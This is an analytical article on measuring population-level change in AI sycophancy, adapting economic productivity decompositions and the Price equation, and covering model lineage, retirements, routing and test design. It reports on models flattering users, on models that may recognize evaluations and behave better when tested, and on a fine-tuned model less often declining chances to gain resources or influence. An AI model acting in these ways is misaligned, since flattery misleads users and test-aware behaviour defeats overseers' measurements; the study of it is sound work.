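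The bias grows with the length of the period. If we measure the whole change in one step, from the original mean of 14 to the final 6.4, the formula of Foster and colleagues gives Family D a contribution of −2.0, double the figure for the second period alone. Griliches and Regev's formula gives −1.24, compared with −0.74 for the second period. Melitz and Polanec's formula still gives −0.6, as it should, because D is the same family with the same users in both calculations.

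*Frontier firms, inefficiency and productivity dynamics* (Zeng, 2020) reviews several other reference levels. John Baldwin and Wulong Gu used the productivity of the firms that leave, because they saw newcomers as replacing those firms. This is reasonable when one product takes over from another, but it gives no answer in the Family D example, where nobody leaves. Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox used the incumbents' productivity, as Melitz and Polanec later did.

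Zeng warns that a split can be mathematically correct and still fail to measure the effect of entry, which requires comparing the market with and without the newcomers. The figure of −0.6 comes from such a comparison, on the assumption that D's users would otherwise have spread across the existing families in proportion to their size. D lowered the mean by 1.2 if all of them would have used Family A, which now scores 10, and made no difference if they would all have used Family C, which scores 4 like D. D's arrival may also have led the other developers to revise their models. The choice of reference level determines how the split is calculated, but the true effect of a new competitor could be larger or smaller than the result.

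### Fast growth in Slovenia

Slovenian manufacturing shows how large the bias can be. Melitz and Polanec had accounting data for the whole sector from 1995 to 2000, when productivity was rising quickly after economic reforms. Their sample grew from 3,867 firms to 4,580, with 2,677 firms present in both years. They measured output as value added per worker and weighted each firm by its share of employment. The results are in log points, which are roughly percentages.

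| Method | Surviving firms | Entry | Exit | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches and Regev | 34.65 | 4.08 | 11.60 | 50.33 |
| Foster and colleagues | 34.47 | 9.90 | 5.96 | 50.33 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 44.90 | −2.25 | 7.68 | 50.33 |

In every year the new firms were less productive than the survivors, so they lowered the average. Over the single year from 1995 to 1996, all three formulas gave entry a similar contribution, between −2.2 and −2.9 points. Over longer periods the results diverged, and the older formulas made entry look like a source of growth because they credited new firms with growth that was taking place everywhere. If sycophancy were falling quickly across all AI models, these formulas would likewise credit new models with part of that general fall.

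Melitz and Polanec also conclude that movement of workers between surviving firms mattered much more than earlier methods suggested. It contributed about 12 points by their method and about 4 by the other two formulas. This conclusion is less convincing than their treatment of entry. They measure movement with Olley and Pakes's covariance, which can change even when no workers move, and they acknowledge that theory doesn't predict which way the methods should differ on this. The result also depends on the scale, since movement's share of the survivors' growth rose from 27% to 36% when they used productivity itself instead of its logarithm.

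Their argument about reference levels casts doubt on one of the main American results. Foster and colleagues call the contribution of net entry robust because it came to 26% of multifactor productivity growth with starting values and 25% with averaged ones. But both formulas count general productivity growth as part of the contribution of new plants, closing plants, or both. The two totals have to be almost equal when new and closing plants have similar shares of output, and here the shares were 21% and 22%, so the agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

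Foster and colleagues publish enough figures to redo the calculation with the other reference levels. The closing plants were about 4% less productive than continuing plants in 1977, and the new plants were about 1% less productive than continuing plants in 1987. With these rounded figures, net entry accounts for roughly 7% of the growth under Melitz and Polanec's formula. The closure of weak plants added about 9%, and the new plants subtracted about 2%.

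Measuring over a long period also mixes what newcomers were like when they arrived with what happened to them later. In 1987, plants that had opened between 1978 and 1982 were more productive than plants that had opened after 1982. Foster and colleagues found evidence that this was both because weak newcomers had closed and because survivors had improved with experience. The same problem would arise with a model family that launched in February and got a major revision in October. A calculation from January to December would count the revision as entry, while monthly calculations would count the launch as entry and the revision as within-lineage change.

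### The Price equation with newcomers

The formula of Foster and colleagues is the closest of the economists' methods to the Price equation. Its within-plant and cross terms add up to Price's second term. Its terms for movement between survivors and for exit add up to Price's covariance, which includes departing families. Holm (2014) therefore calls the method a slight generalization of Price's equation in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*.

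*Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) extends the Price equation to allow any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants. The later population can then include members with no ancestors in the earlier one, such as migrants. The original equation is a special case of the extended one.

Frank's simplified version of this extension compares newcomers with the starting mean, so Family D contributes −1.0, the same as in the formula of Foster and colleagues. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's own equation is symmetric between the start and the end of the period. A symmetric treatment compares members without descendants with the rest of the starting population, and members without ancestors with the rest of the ending population. Family D's contribution is then the ending mean of 6.4 minus the mean of 7 for the families with ancestors, or −0.6.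 Biologists and economists thus face the same choice, and the symmetric option gives Melitz and Polanec's answer.

### Evolutionary economists and Price

A few economists have used Price's equation directly. Esben Sloth Andersen argued in *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004) that evolutionary economics needed general statistical tools and that biology already had them. He called Price's two terms the selection effect and the innovation effect. Holm cites Andersen and Stanley Metcalfe, another evolutionary economist, as holding that economists could learn from such work in biology, but adds that applications to economic data were still lacking. One application, *Entrepreneurs and Economic Selection*, found systematic differences between manufacturing and services in how Danish labor productivity evolved.

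Holm's contribution is to apply the Price equation recursively, so that it covers both movement between firms within an industry and movement between industries. Earlier studies, including that of Foster and colleagues, usually split the change within each industry and then averaged the results. Holm objects that the weights in such averages are fairly arbitrary and that the averages leave out movement between industries. In Danish data for 1992 to 2010, labor moved from manufacturing to services, where output per worker is lower. This partly canceled the movement toward more productive firms within each industry, so the usual one-level method made selection among firms look weaker than it was.

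The same thing could happen with AI if use grew fastest in a market where models are more sycophantic. Suppose two families serve as companions and two as coding assistants, and no developer revises a model:

| Family | Market | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Companions | 20% → 20% | 30 |
| Q | Companions | 20% → 40% | 20 |
| R | Coding | 30% → 10% | 10 |
| S | Coding | 30% → 30% | 2 |

The overall mean rises from 13.6 to 15.6, so the sorting term is +2.0, even though the less sycophantic family gained ground on its rival in both markets. A two-level split attributes +3.8 to the growth of the companion market and −1.8 to movement between rivals within each market. An analyst with only the one-level figure would wrongly conclude that the more sycophantic families were gaining on their rivals.

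Holm leaves out the cross term because he is interested in selection and treats change within firms as the residual. Economists had more often been interested in improvement within firms, so they isolated it. A study of AI behavior covers both shifts in usage and model revision, so neither discipline's habit is a good reason to leave out the cross term.

Holm also points out that selection based on starting productivity requires productivity to persist. If a firm's ranking changed at random from month to month, its starting productivity would be a poor predictor of its productivity when customers chose it later. Large productivity differences between firms do tend to persist. It is less certain that differences in sycophancy between model families persist, since a single update can remove them, which is another reason to keep the periods short.

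### What an AI study should report

An analyst should first decide whether each new model is a newcomer or continues an older family. The analyst should then rescale the shares of the families in use throughout the period to add up to 100%, so that a newcomer's arrival doesn't count as movement between them. For these families, a study should report the sorting term with starting scores, the within-lineage term with starting shares, and the cross term on its own, so that readers can put the cross term wherever their question requires. It should report entry and exit on separate lines, using Melitz and Polanec's reference levels.

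For the two periods of the running example, the report would look like this, in points of the sycophancy score:

| | First period | Second period | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting among existing families | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Within-lineage change | −4.1 | −2.0 | −6.1 |
| Cross term | +1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Entry of Family D | none | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Change in the mean | −5.0 | −2.6 | −7.6 |

In the second period, A, B and C lost users to D in proportion to their size. Their shares relative to one another therefore stayed the same, so sorting among existing families is zero. The rescaling and the reference level for D together keep the existing families' revisions at the full −2.0 points.

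The study should also report the range of results from assigning the cross term differently. In the first period, sorting accounts for between 18% and 50% of the fall, so revision accounts for at least half under any assignment. A claim that revision accounted for three-quarters would hold only under some assignments, and justifying the one used would require showing when users moved and when developers released their revisions.

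If the data allow, the analyst should repeat the calculation for shorter periods and, where families serve different markets, at two levels. Above all, the study should publish each family's share and score at every date. Readers can then apply any of the formulas and check whether two studies disagree because of the models or because of the arithmetic.

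## What counts as one lineage, and who decides when a new model continues it?

The entry example in the previous section treated Family D as a newcomer. D took 20% of usage with a sycophancy score of 4, families A, B and C each improved by 2 points, and the mean fell by 2.6 points, from 9 to 6.4. If the developer of Family C had released D, announced it as C's successor and kept both in service, an analyst could reasonably count C and D as one family. The models and their users would be the same, but the 0.6 points that D contributed through entry would move to the sorting term.

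The table shows how the split depends on the choice of units. It uses Price's formula.

| Treatment | Sorting | Within-lineage | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is a newcomer | 0 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| D continues Family C | −0.6 | −2.0 | none |
| D continues Family B | 0 | −2.6 | none |
| D continues Family A | +0.6 | −3.2 | none |
| Every release is a separate unit | 0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| The whole industry is one lineage | 0 | −2.6 | none |

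D's parent matters because the sorting term multiplies D's 20% share of usage by the difference between the parent's starting score and the mean. Family A started at 12, 3 points above the mean, so making A the parent gives 0.2 × 3 = +0.6. Family C started 3 points below the mean, which gives −0.6, and Family B started at the mean, which gives 0. The same launch can therefore look like a move toward sycophantic families, a move away from them, or neither.

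The fifth row assumes that A, B and C improved because their developers replaced the old versions with new ones. No unit lasts from start to end, so the within-lineage term is zero by construction. Melitz and Polanec's method also fails, because it compares newcomers with surviving members and there are none. Entry accounts for the whole fall if the reference level is the starting mean, and exit does if it is the ending mean. If the old and new versions had both been in use at both dates, the fall would have counted as sorting.

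In the last row, the industry has 100% of usage at both dates. It can't gain or lose share, so the sorting term would be zero whatever users did.

### Four possible units

An analyst could track model versions, model families, developers or products. A product here is the app or service people use, such as ChatGPT, regardless of which models run behind it.

| Unit | What counts as sorting | What counts as within-lineage change | Question it answers |
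|---|---|---|---|
| Version | All movement between models | Changes around fixed weights, such as a new system prompt | Does behavior change because different models answer? |
| Family | Movement between series of models | New versions in a series and movement between them | Do people change to another series, or does their series change? |
| Developer | Movement between companies | Everything a company does with its own models | Does competition change behavior by moving users between companies? |
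| Product | Movement between apps and services | Changes to the models and settings behind an app | What happens to people who stay with the same app? |

Families are the hardest of these to define. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, as the first to combine the company's Codex and GPT-5 training stacks. It continues both series, so assigning it to only one is arbitrary.

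A developer can also offer different models in different products. OpenAI offers its models in ChatGPT and through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to them, and it can remove a model from one while keeping it in the other. The API also has an entry called chat-latest, which OpenAI says points to the latest model available to ChatGPT's paying users. A customer who uses chat-latest is following the product and gets a new model whenever OpenAI updates that entry.

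A single version can behave differently for different people. ChatGPT users can choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the replies are. If many of them chose a more flattering style, average sycophancy could rise without any change in each version's share of usage. To count this as sorting, an analyst would have to treat each setting as a separate unit.

For a headline figure, the developer is the safest of the four units, because it is usually clear which company made a model. The recursive form of the Price equation can then split each developer's contribution into shifts in usage between its model families and change within them. Disagreement about where one family ends affects only this second split, and the figure for shifts between companies stays the same.

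### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and made it the default in ChatGPT in place of GPT-4o. According to that day's release notes, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, OpenAI retired eight older models. Each account lost access to them as soon as it received GPT-5, and conversations that had used one of them reopened in a GPT-5 model.

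On OpenAI's sycophancy test, gpt-5-main scored 0.093 lower than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had been answering 60% of the conversations in a market and gpt-5-main took over all of them, the market's mean would have fallen by 0.6 × 0.093, or about 0.056. This fall counts as change within a lineage if the two models are treated as one lineage, or as one model exiting and another entering if each version is treated separately. Either way, it would be misleading to describe the fall as a movement of users, because the users didn't choose to switch models.

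Many of them objected. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. VentureBeat reported that by August 12 it was back in the model menu for all paying users. Free users didn't get the option. According to OpenAI (2026), the Plus and Pro subscribers who had asked for GPT-4o needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and they preferred its conversational style and warmth.

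In the same notice, dated January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It wrote that most usage had shifted to GPT-5.2 and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the retirement and adds that the model would remain available through the API.

If 0.1% of users accounted for 0.1% of usage, and GPT-5.2 scored the same as gpt-5-main, the remaining use of GPT-4o would have raised ChatGPT's mean by about 0.0001. People who make an effort to keep an old model may use it more than average. At ten times the average, they would account for about 1% of usage and raise the mean by about 0.001, still small next to the 0.093 gap.

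The 0.1% figure is a less useful measure of what people preferred. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI doesn't give the percentage among them. If the figure refers to all users and one in twenty paid, then 2% of paying users chose GPT-4o each day, and each of them had to select it instead of the default. GPT-4o's earlier popularity is no better evidence of preference. Willison notes that many people had stayed with it because it was the default and the menu of alternatives was confusing.

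### Who names the successor?

Providers publish lists of successors, but these lists serve different purposes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 matches models with similar roles, so it pairs o4-mini, a small reasoning model, with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The release notes that Willison quotes show where conversations went. Conversations from o4-mini reopen in GPT-5, as do those from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and two other models. The system card's table omits GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, so an analyst who relied on it would record their disappearance as exit, even though OpenAI had sent their conversations to GPT-5.

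For its API, OpenAI has another kind of list, which recommends a replacement for each model it plans to shut down. Two older image models, gpt-image-1-mini and gpt-image-1.5, have the same two recommended replacements, so two predecessors lead to two successors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also recommends replacements and warns that requests to a retired model fail. A customer then has to choose another model, possibly from another company, so a recommendation is weaker evidence of continuity than an automatic transfer.

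It can also be unclear what a provider is retiring. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the shutdown of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot, and, if so, which model it would point to. If the undated name moved to a new model, customers using gpt-5-mini would switch without changing their software, while customers using the dated snapshot would have to change theirs.

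A workable rule is to define lineage by where usage moves. If a provider transfers an old model's conversations to a new one by default, the new model continues the old one. Otherwise, the provider's recommended replacement can be treated as the provisional successor until usage records show where customers went. A model with neither link is a newcomer. When one model replaces several, as GPT-5 did, the analyst can group the old models into a single starting family and use the weighted mean of their scores as the family's score.

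The analyst should fix these links before looking at the trait scores, because choosing D's parent afterward would amount to choosing the sign of the sorting term. The analyst should also publish the links with the result.

### Chosen and imposed shifts

OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o counts as sorting under Vrba and Gould's definition if the units are versions, but users didn't do the sorting. A study should therefore separate *chosen shifts*, in which users change models while they can still use the old one, from *imposed shifts*, in which the provider changes which model answers.

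Suppose a developer's old model has 60% of usage and a sycophancy score of 20, and a rival's model has the other 40% and scores 10. The usage-weighted mean is 16. The developer replaces its model with one that scores 8. After complaints, it restores the old model for paying users. Some of them go back to it, while other users leave for the rival.

| Step | Usage that moves | Score before and after | Effect on the mean |
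|---|---|---|---|
| The developer switches everyone to the new model | 60% | 20 → 8 | −7.2 |
| Some paying users return to the old model | 5% | 8 → 20 | +0.6 |
| Some users leave for the rival | 5% | 8 → 10 | +0.1 |
| All steps | | | −6.5 |

The developer's decision lowered the mean by 7.2 points, while users' own choices raised it by 0.7. Because the old model's share falls from 60% to 5%, anyone using the version-level result as evidence about users' preferences would get the direction wrong and conclude that users had rejected a flattering model.

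This calculation requires the order of events, which is available from the provider's release dates. When applied to only the starting and ending figures, with the developer as the unit, Price's formula gives −0.5 for sorting and −6.0 for within-lineage change, because it uses the old model's score for the users who left for the rival.

The decision to change models is often split among several parties. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI let customers on its Team plan keep several older models for 60 days, while on the Enterprise plan an administrator had to switch the old models back on. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for later models. If the administrator leaves the setting off, the customer as a whole has a choice but its individual employees don't. When a provider shuts down a model in its API, the provider decides when customers must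 stop using it, and the customers choose what to use instead.

Some users also respond to a model's retirement by building their own replacement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who did this just before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The retirement forced them to stop using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but they chose what to do next. If their versions ran on GPT-4o through the API, version-level data would show no movement, while product-level data would show them leaving ChatGPT.

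A study could handle these cases by recording who decided that a move would happen and who chose its destination. It would then report separately on moves where users made both decisions, moves where the provider made both, and all other moves. If the last group is large, the study can't support a firm claim about what users chose.

Imposed shifts can still depend on users. When Altman announced GPT-4o's return, he wrote that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it, so its low usage later counted toward its retirement. OpenAI also wrote that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which means users' complaints influenced the within-lineage term too. The labels "chosen" and "imposed" therefore identify only who made each shift.

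### Ancestry among open models

An open model's descendants may come from thousands of developers. The largest record of such descent is on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, uses data on 1.86 million models there. It traces ancestry through metadata tags that identify the model each one came from and how it was adapted. The main ways are *fine-tuning* (further training), *quantization* (storing the weights less precisely so that the model takes fewer resources to run), adding an *adapter* (a small set of trained weights), and merging.

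IBM's granite-3.1 has 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original model, five of them by fine-tuning and the rest by quantization. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

Laufer and colleagues measured how similar the wording of two models' metadata was, using only fine-tuning links to define families. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs did. But siblings, models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled that parent. If each child had copied its parent's metadata with random changes, it would have been closer to its parent than to its siblings, so the result suggests that developers tend to change the same things in the same direction.

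Individual traits followed the same pattern. The license changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child links, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive licenses. The listed task, such as translation or text generation, changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fitted an ordering.

A within-lineage term depends more on the direction of change than on its frequency. If fine-tuning made half of all models more sycophantic and the other half less so by the same amount, the changes would cancel out when the models had equal usage. The changes in licenses and tasks were too one-sided to cancel out. It is unknown whether changes in behavior are also one-sided, because the study took its traits from descriptions of the models rather than tests of their replies. Siblings may also look alike partly because their developers used the same software,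 since about 30% of derived models have documentation that includes phrases such as "automatically generated".

The study also counted each link once, regardless of how many people used the child model. A usage-weighted mean would give most of the weight to popular models. Derived models make up a sizeable share of downloads on Hugging Face, though a download isn't the same as use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining (more of the broad initial training) for 16%, and quantized models for 4%.

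"Family" has a narrower meaning in these records than it does for a company's products. Laufer and colleagues treated Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of the same model series, as unrelated because each was listed as its own base model. A new generation that a developer trains from scratch would also have no parent. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 were open models and OpenAI had trained GPT-5 from scratch, these records would show no link between them, even though GPT-5 took over GPT-4o's users. Because deriving a model from another's weights is different from replacing it as a product, a study that covers both open and closed models has to use one definition of lineage throughout.

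Many parent links are also missing. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify a parent. Some of the others are original models, but an adapted model with no recorded parent would wrongly count as a newcomer, and its whole contribution would be assigned to the entry term.

Documentation doesn't always identify a model's direct parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that looks for model names in the *model card*, the document that describes a model. The names it found included the correct parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed more than 800,000 models and found that cards often named the original ancestor instead of the direct parent. This error is harmless if the unit is the whole family tree,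 but it would spoil a comparison of parents with their children.

### Merged models, distilled models and routers

A table with one parent per model can't represent a *merged model*, which a developer makes by combining the weights of two or more existing models. Laufer and colleagues found merging much rarer than other kinds of adaptation and left it out of their comparison of relatives. But rare models can still matter if people use them. Horwitz and colleagues report that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and that merged language models have 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants.

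Suppose open models A and B each have half of all usage, with sycophancy scores of 20 and 10. Someone merges them into model M, which scores 12 and takes 40% of usage, equally from both. A and B keep 30% each and don't change. The usage-weighted mean score falls by 1.2 points, from 15 to 13.8.

| Treatment of M | Sorting | Within-lineage | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| M continues A | +2.0 | −3.2 | none |
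| M continues B | −2.0 | +0.8 | none |
| M continues both equally | 0 | −1.2 | none |
| M is a newcomer | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |

Choosing one parent for M creates a sorting term of plus or minus 2 points, even though neither original model gained usage relative to the other. Dividing M's usage between the parents avoids this, and Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's extended equation allows a model to have more than one parent. The analyst still has to choose the fractions by convention. If the developer combined 70% of A's weights with 30% of B's, the analyst could divide the usage in the same proportions, but M's behavior might not reflect them.

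Analysts can use statistical tests to look for ancestors missing from the records. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods pick only the most likely source, so they miss the other ancestors of a merged model or one fine-tuned several times. It proposes a test for finding every model unusually similar to the one under study, which gives a set of ancestors at a chosen confidence level. The analyst would still have to decide how much usage to assign to each ancestor.

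Merges also connect families. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected network. An analyst who treated every connected group as a lineage would then find only one lineage, and the sorting term would be zero.

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits without inheriting any of its weights. If a developer trains an open Qwen model on replies from a Claude model, a record of weights will show Qwen as the only parent, even if the student's sycophancy came from Claude. In a study of usage shares, the rule of following usage determines the student's lineage, regardless of where its weights or behavior came from. If the student replaces an earlier model in an app, it continues that model, and otherwise it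 is a newcomer. The study should record the teacher separately because it helps explain why the student behaves as it does.

*Routers* put several models behind one name without creating new ones. When an o4-mini conversation reopened in GPT-5, the next reply could come from gpt-5-main, from gpt-5-thinking or, once the user had reached a usage limit, from a smaller version. Because o4-mini has no single successor to enter in the table, the analyst has to treat GPT-5 as a family and weight each model by its share of the replies. Changes in routing then count as movement between versions of that family. These changes are mostly imposed on users, although OpenAI trains the router partly on users' behavior, including when they switch models and which responses they prefer.

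Routing can also override a user's choice of model. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a model without extended reasoning. GPT-4o was such a model, and paying users could still select it. A record of selected models would therefore list some of GPT-5 Instant's replies under GPT-4o.

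## What data would a sound measurement need?

Usage records have to identify the model that answered each request, because routing can override a user's choice. An analyst also needs two other tables.

| Table | Minimum contents | Who holds it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage shares | Each version's share of use at two or more dates | Providers, for their own models; services that pass on requests; web-analytics firms, as estimates | A model that nobody uses counts as much as ChatGPT's default |
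| Trait scores | A score on the same test for every version in use at each date | Anyone who can query the models, until the provider withdraws them | Shifts in usage have no known effect on behavior |
| Ancestry | Each version's successor, or a note that it has none | Providers, in release notes and lists of replacements | Every new release counts as entry and every retired one as exit |

The scores are the most urgent to collect because outsiders can't test a closed model after its provider withdraws it. For example, nobody can now measure how GPT-4o behaved inside ChatGPT unless they saved its replies before February 2026. A provider could still release old usage records years later, and old release notes stay readable.

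Each version also needs a new score at each date, because providers can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested a GPT-5 model twice, two months apart, through the same API name. In the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

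### An example from Minecraft

In *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) collected data of this kind for online communities on servers for the building game Minecraft. Administrators of these servers install small programs called plugins to enforce rules. The trait was the fraction of a server's rules of a given type, such as rules that give administrators more control. The weight was the server's share of all active players.

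Two features of the design would suit an AI study. Every server reported its plugins in the same format, so all were measured the same way. Zhong and colleagues also grouped the data by month, because the median server lasted only nine weeks and a longer period would have missed many servers.

Their sample is a less suitable example to follow. They polled 370,000 servers over two years and kept 14,859, or 4%. The servers they dropped included about 70,000 that had lasted less than a month. If the rules of these quickest failures differed from those of the surviving servers, leaving them out would distort the sorting term. An AI study that scored only successful models would have the same bias.

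Zhong and colleagues also assumed that changes in a server's rules were unrelated to its growth, which let them drop fitness from the second term of the Price equation. If that assumption is wrong, the two terms no longer add up to the change in the mean, because the cross term has been left out. Model revisions may well be related to growth, so an AI study shouldn't make this assumption.

The Minecraft data had no ancestry table either, so when a server closed, Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether its members took its rules to a new one. For AI, providers' records can often supply the missing ancestry.

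### Keeping the test fixed

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same questions, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to 0.1.

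| Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Code accepted as returned | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

The two rows on code describe the same replies. In June, GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which made an automatic checker reject it. Without the marks, the June version's code was better than the March version's.

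Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, criticized the first version of the study for checking only whether the code ran as returned. They also pointed out that all 500 numbers in its prime-number test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite". In their view, GPT-4's behavior had changed, but there was no evidence that it had become less capable.

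The figures in the table come from a later version of the study, which includes 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 points in that version. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so more than half would have been even and easy to recognize, while Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30.

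Their objection is strong against claims about ability, but it matters less for a study of traits, because a switch from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite" is a real change in behavior. But the size of the measured change depended heavily on the questions, and using the same badly chosen test each time doesn't correct for that. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, also warned in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to say in general whether either model is getting better or worse.

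Small changes to a sycophancy test can also have large effects on its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval, which measures how often a model gives in when a user objects to its answer. Naming an alternative answer in the objection made models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. If a research team started naming alternatives between two measurement dates, the within-lineage term would show a large revision that no developer had made.

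Using identical wording at both dates prevents that error, but the wording can still favor one model over another. Gupta and colleagues moved an answer-format instruction from the objection to the original question and reworded it slightly. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The sorting term depends on differences between families, so averaging results over several wordings is safer.

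The definition of sycophancy also matters. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found five ways of measuring it in the literature, and no research that checked whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. In one comparison, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT, which tests whether models protect a user's self-image. A shift in usage toward Gemini could therefore raise average sycophancy on SycEval and lower it on ELEPHANT.

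### Testing what people use

Researchers usually test models through an API because it is easy to automate. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. Most people use a website or app instead, where the provider may add its own system prompt, memory features and routing.

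Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through their consumer websites and their APIs. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Models were generally more sycophantic on the websites, but the difference varied significantly between models. In one part of the test, Klem and Peters presented each conflict from both sides and counted how often a model cleared both parties. DeepSeek did so in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through its API.

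Testing models through the API instead of the app biases the two terms only if the gap between API and app scores varies from model to model. A constant gap, such as five points for every model, cancels out because both terms depend only on differences between scores. Klem and Peters summarize results from Kirgis and colleagues in which average sycophancy fell from 1.98 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for GPT-5 through the API, but from 1.66 to 0.78 in ChatGPT. Using the API figures would overstate the revision's effect for ChatGPT users by more than a third, although Kirgis and colleagues didn't report whether the differences between the two routes were statistically significant.

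People also use models through the API, so a complete study would score each access route separately and weight each score by that route's share of total use. For the API, it would need the system prompts that customers write, which can affect behavior more than the model's generation does. *The Granularity Gap* found that telling Gemini models to put truth ahead of agreement lowered their mean sycophancy by 1.05 points on a five-point scale, from 2.21 to 1.16. Without that instruction, mean sycophancy rose by 0.74 points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5.

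A sound measurement would also need a record of reasoning settings. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would decline chances to gain resources or influence that its task didn't require. With reasoning on, it declined about as often as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it declined 30 percentage points less often. If a provider shortened reasoning to save money, users might see different behavior from the same weights.

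### Graders and models that recognize a test

In most of these studies, another AI model grades the replies. Kaplan argues that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, because a bias that stays the same before and after a change cancels out in the comparison. The same grader therefore has to score the replies from both dates. The program behind *The Granularity Gap* could switch to a different grader when it reached a usage limit, and it didn't record which one scored each reply. In a check that used DeepSeek V3 as the grader, scores were 0.34 points lower on average, a gap nearly as large as the 0.40-point difference between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 across all conditions.

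A provider can withdraw a grader too. An open-weight grader avoids this problem, since researchers can keep a copy. They should also save every reply so they can regrade the replies from both dates if they have to change the grader.

A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. According to studies that Kaplan reviews, larger models are better at recognizing tests, and one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. If each new version were better at spotting tests and flattered less when it did, the within-lineage term would include an improvement that users never received. Using the same test for every version wouldn't remove this error, because the error would grow as the versions got better at spotting the test.

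Kaplan had two AI graders rate how much each of his questions looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less change than the others, but he couldn't rule out that looking like a test had an effect. Researchers could repeat this check and use messages from real users. They should also keep some questions private, because a model may have seen public ones in training. Narayanan and Kapoor listed this problem, known as contamination, among the hard problems of evaluation in an October 2023 talk.

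### Scores that already exist

The closest thing to a ready-made table of trait scores is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They sent 60 fixed messages, with the same system prompt, to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, the user leaned toward one side of a decision, such as how much money to give away. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the points for and against that side in each model's first reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average, and sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

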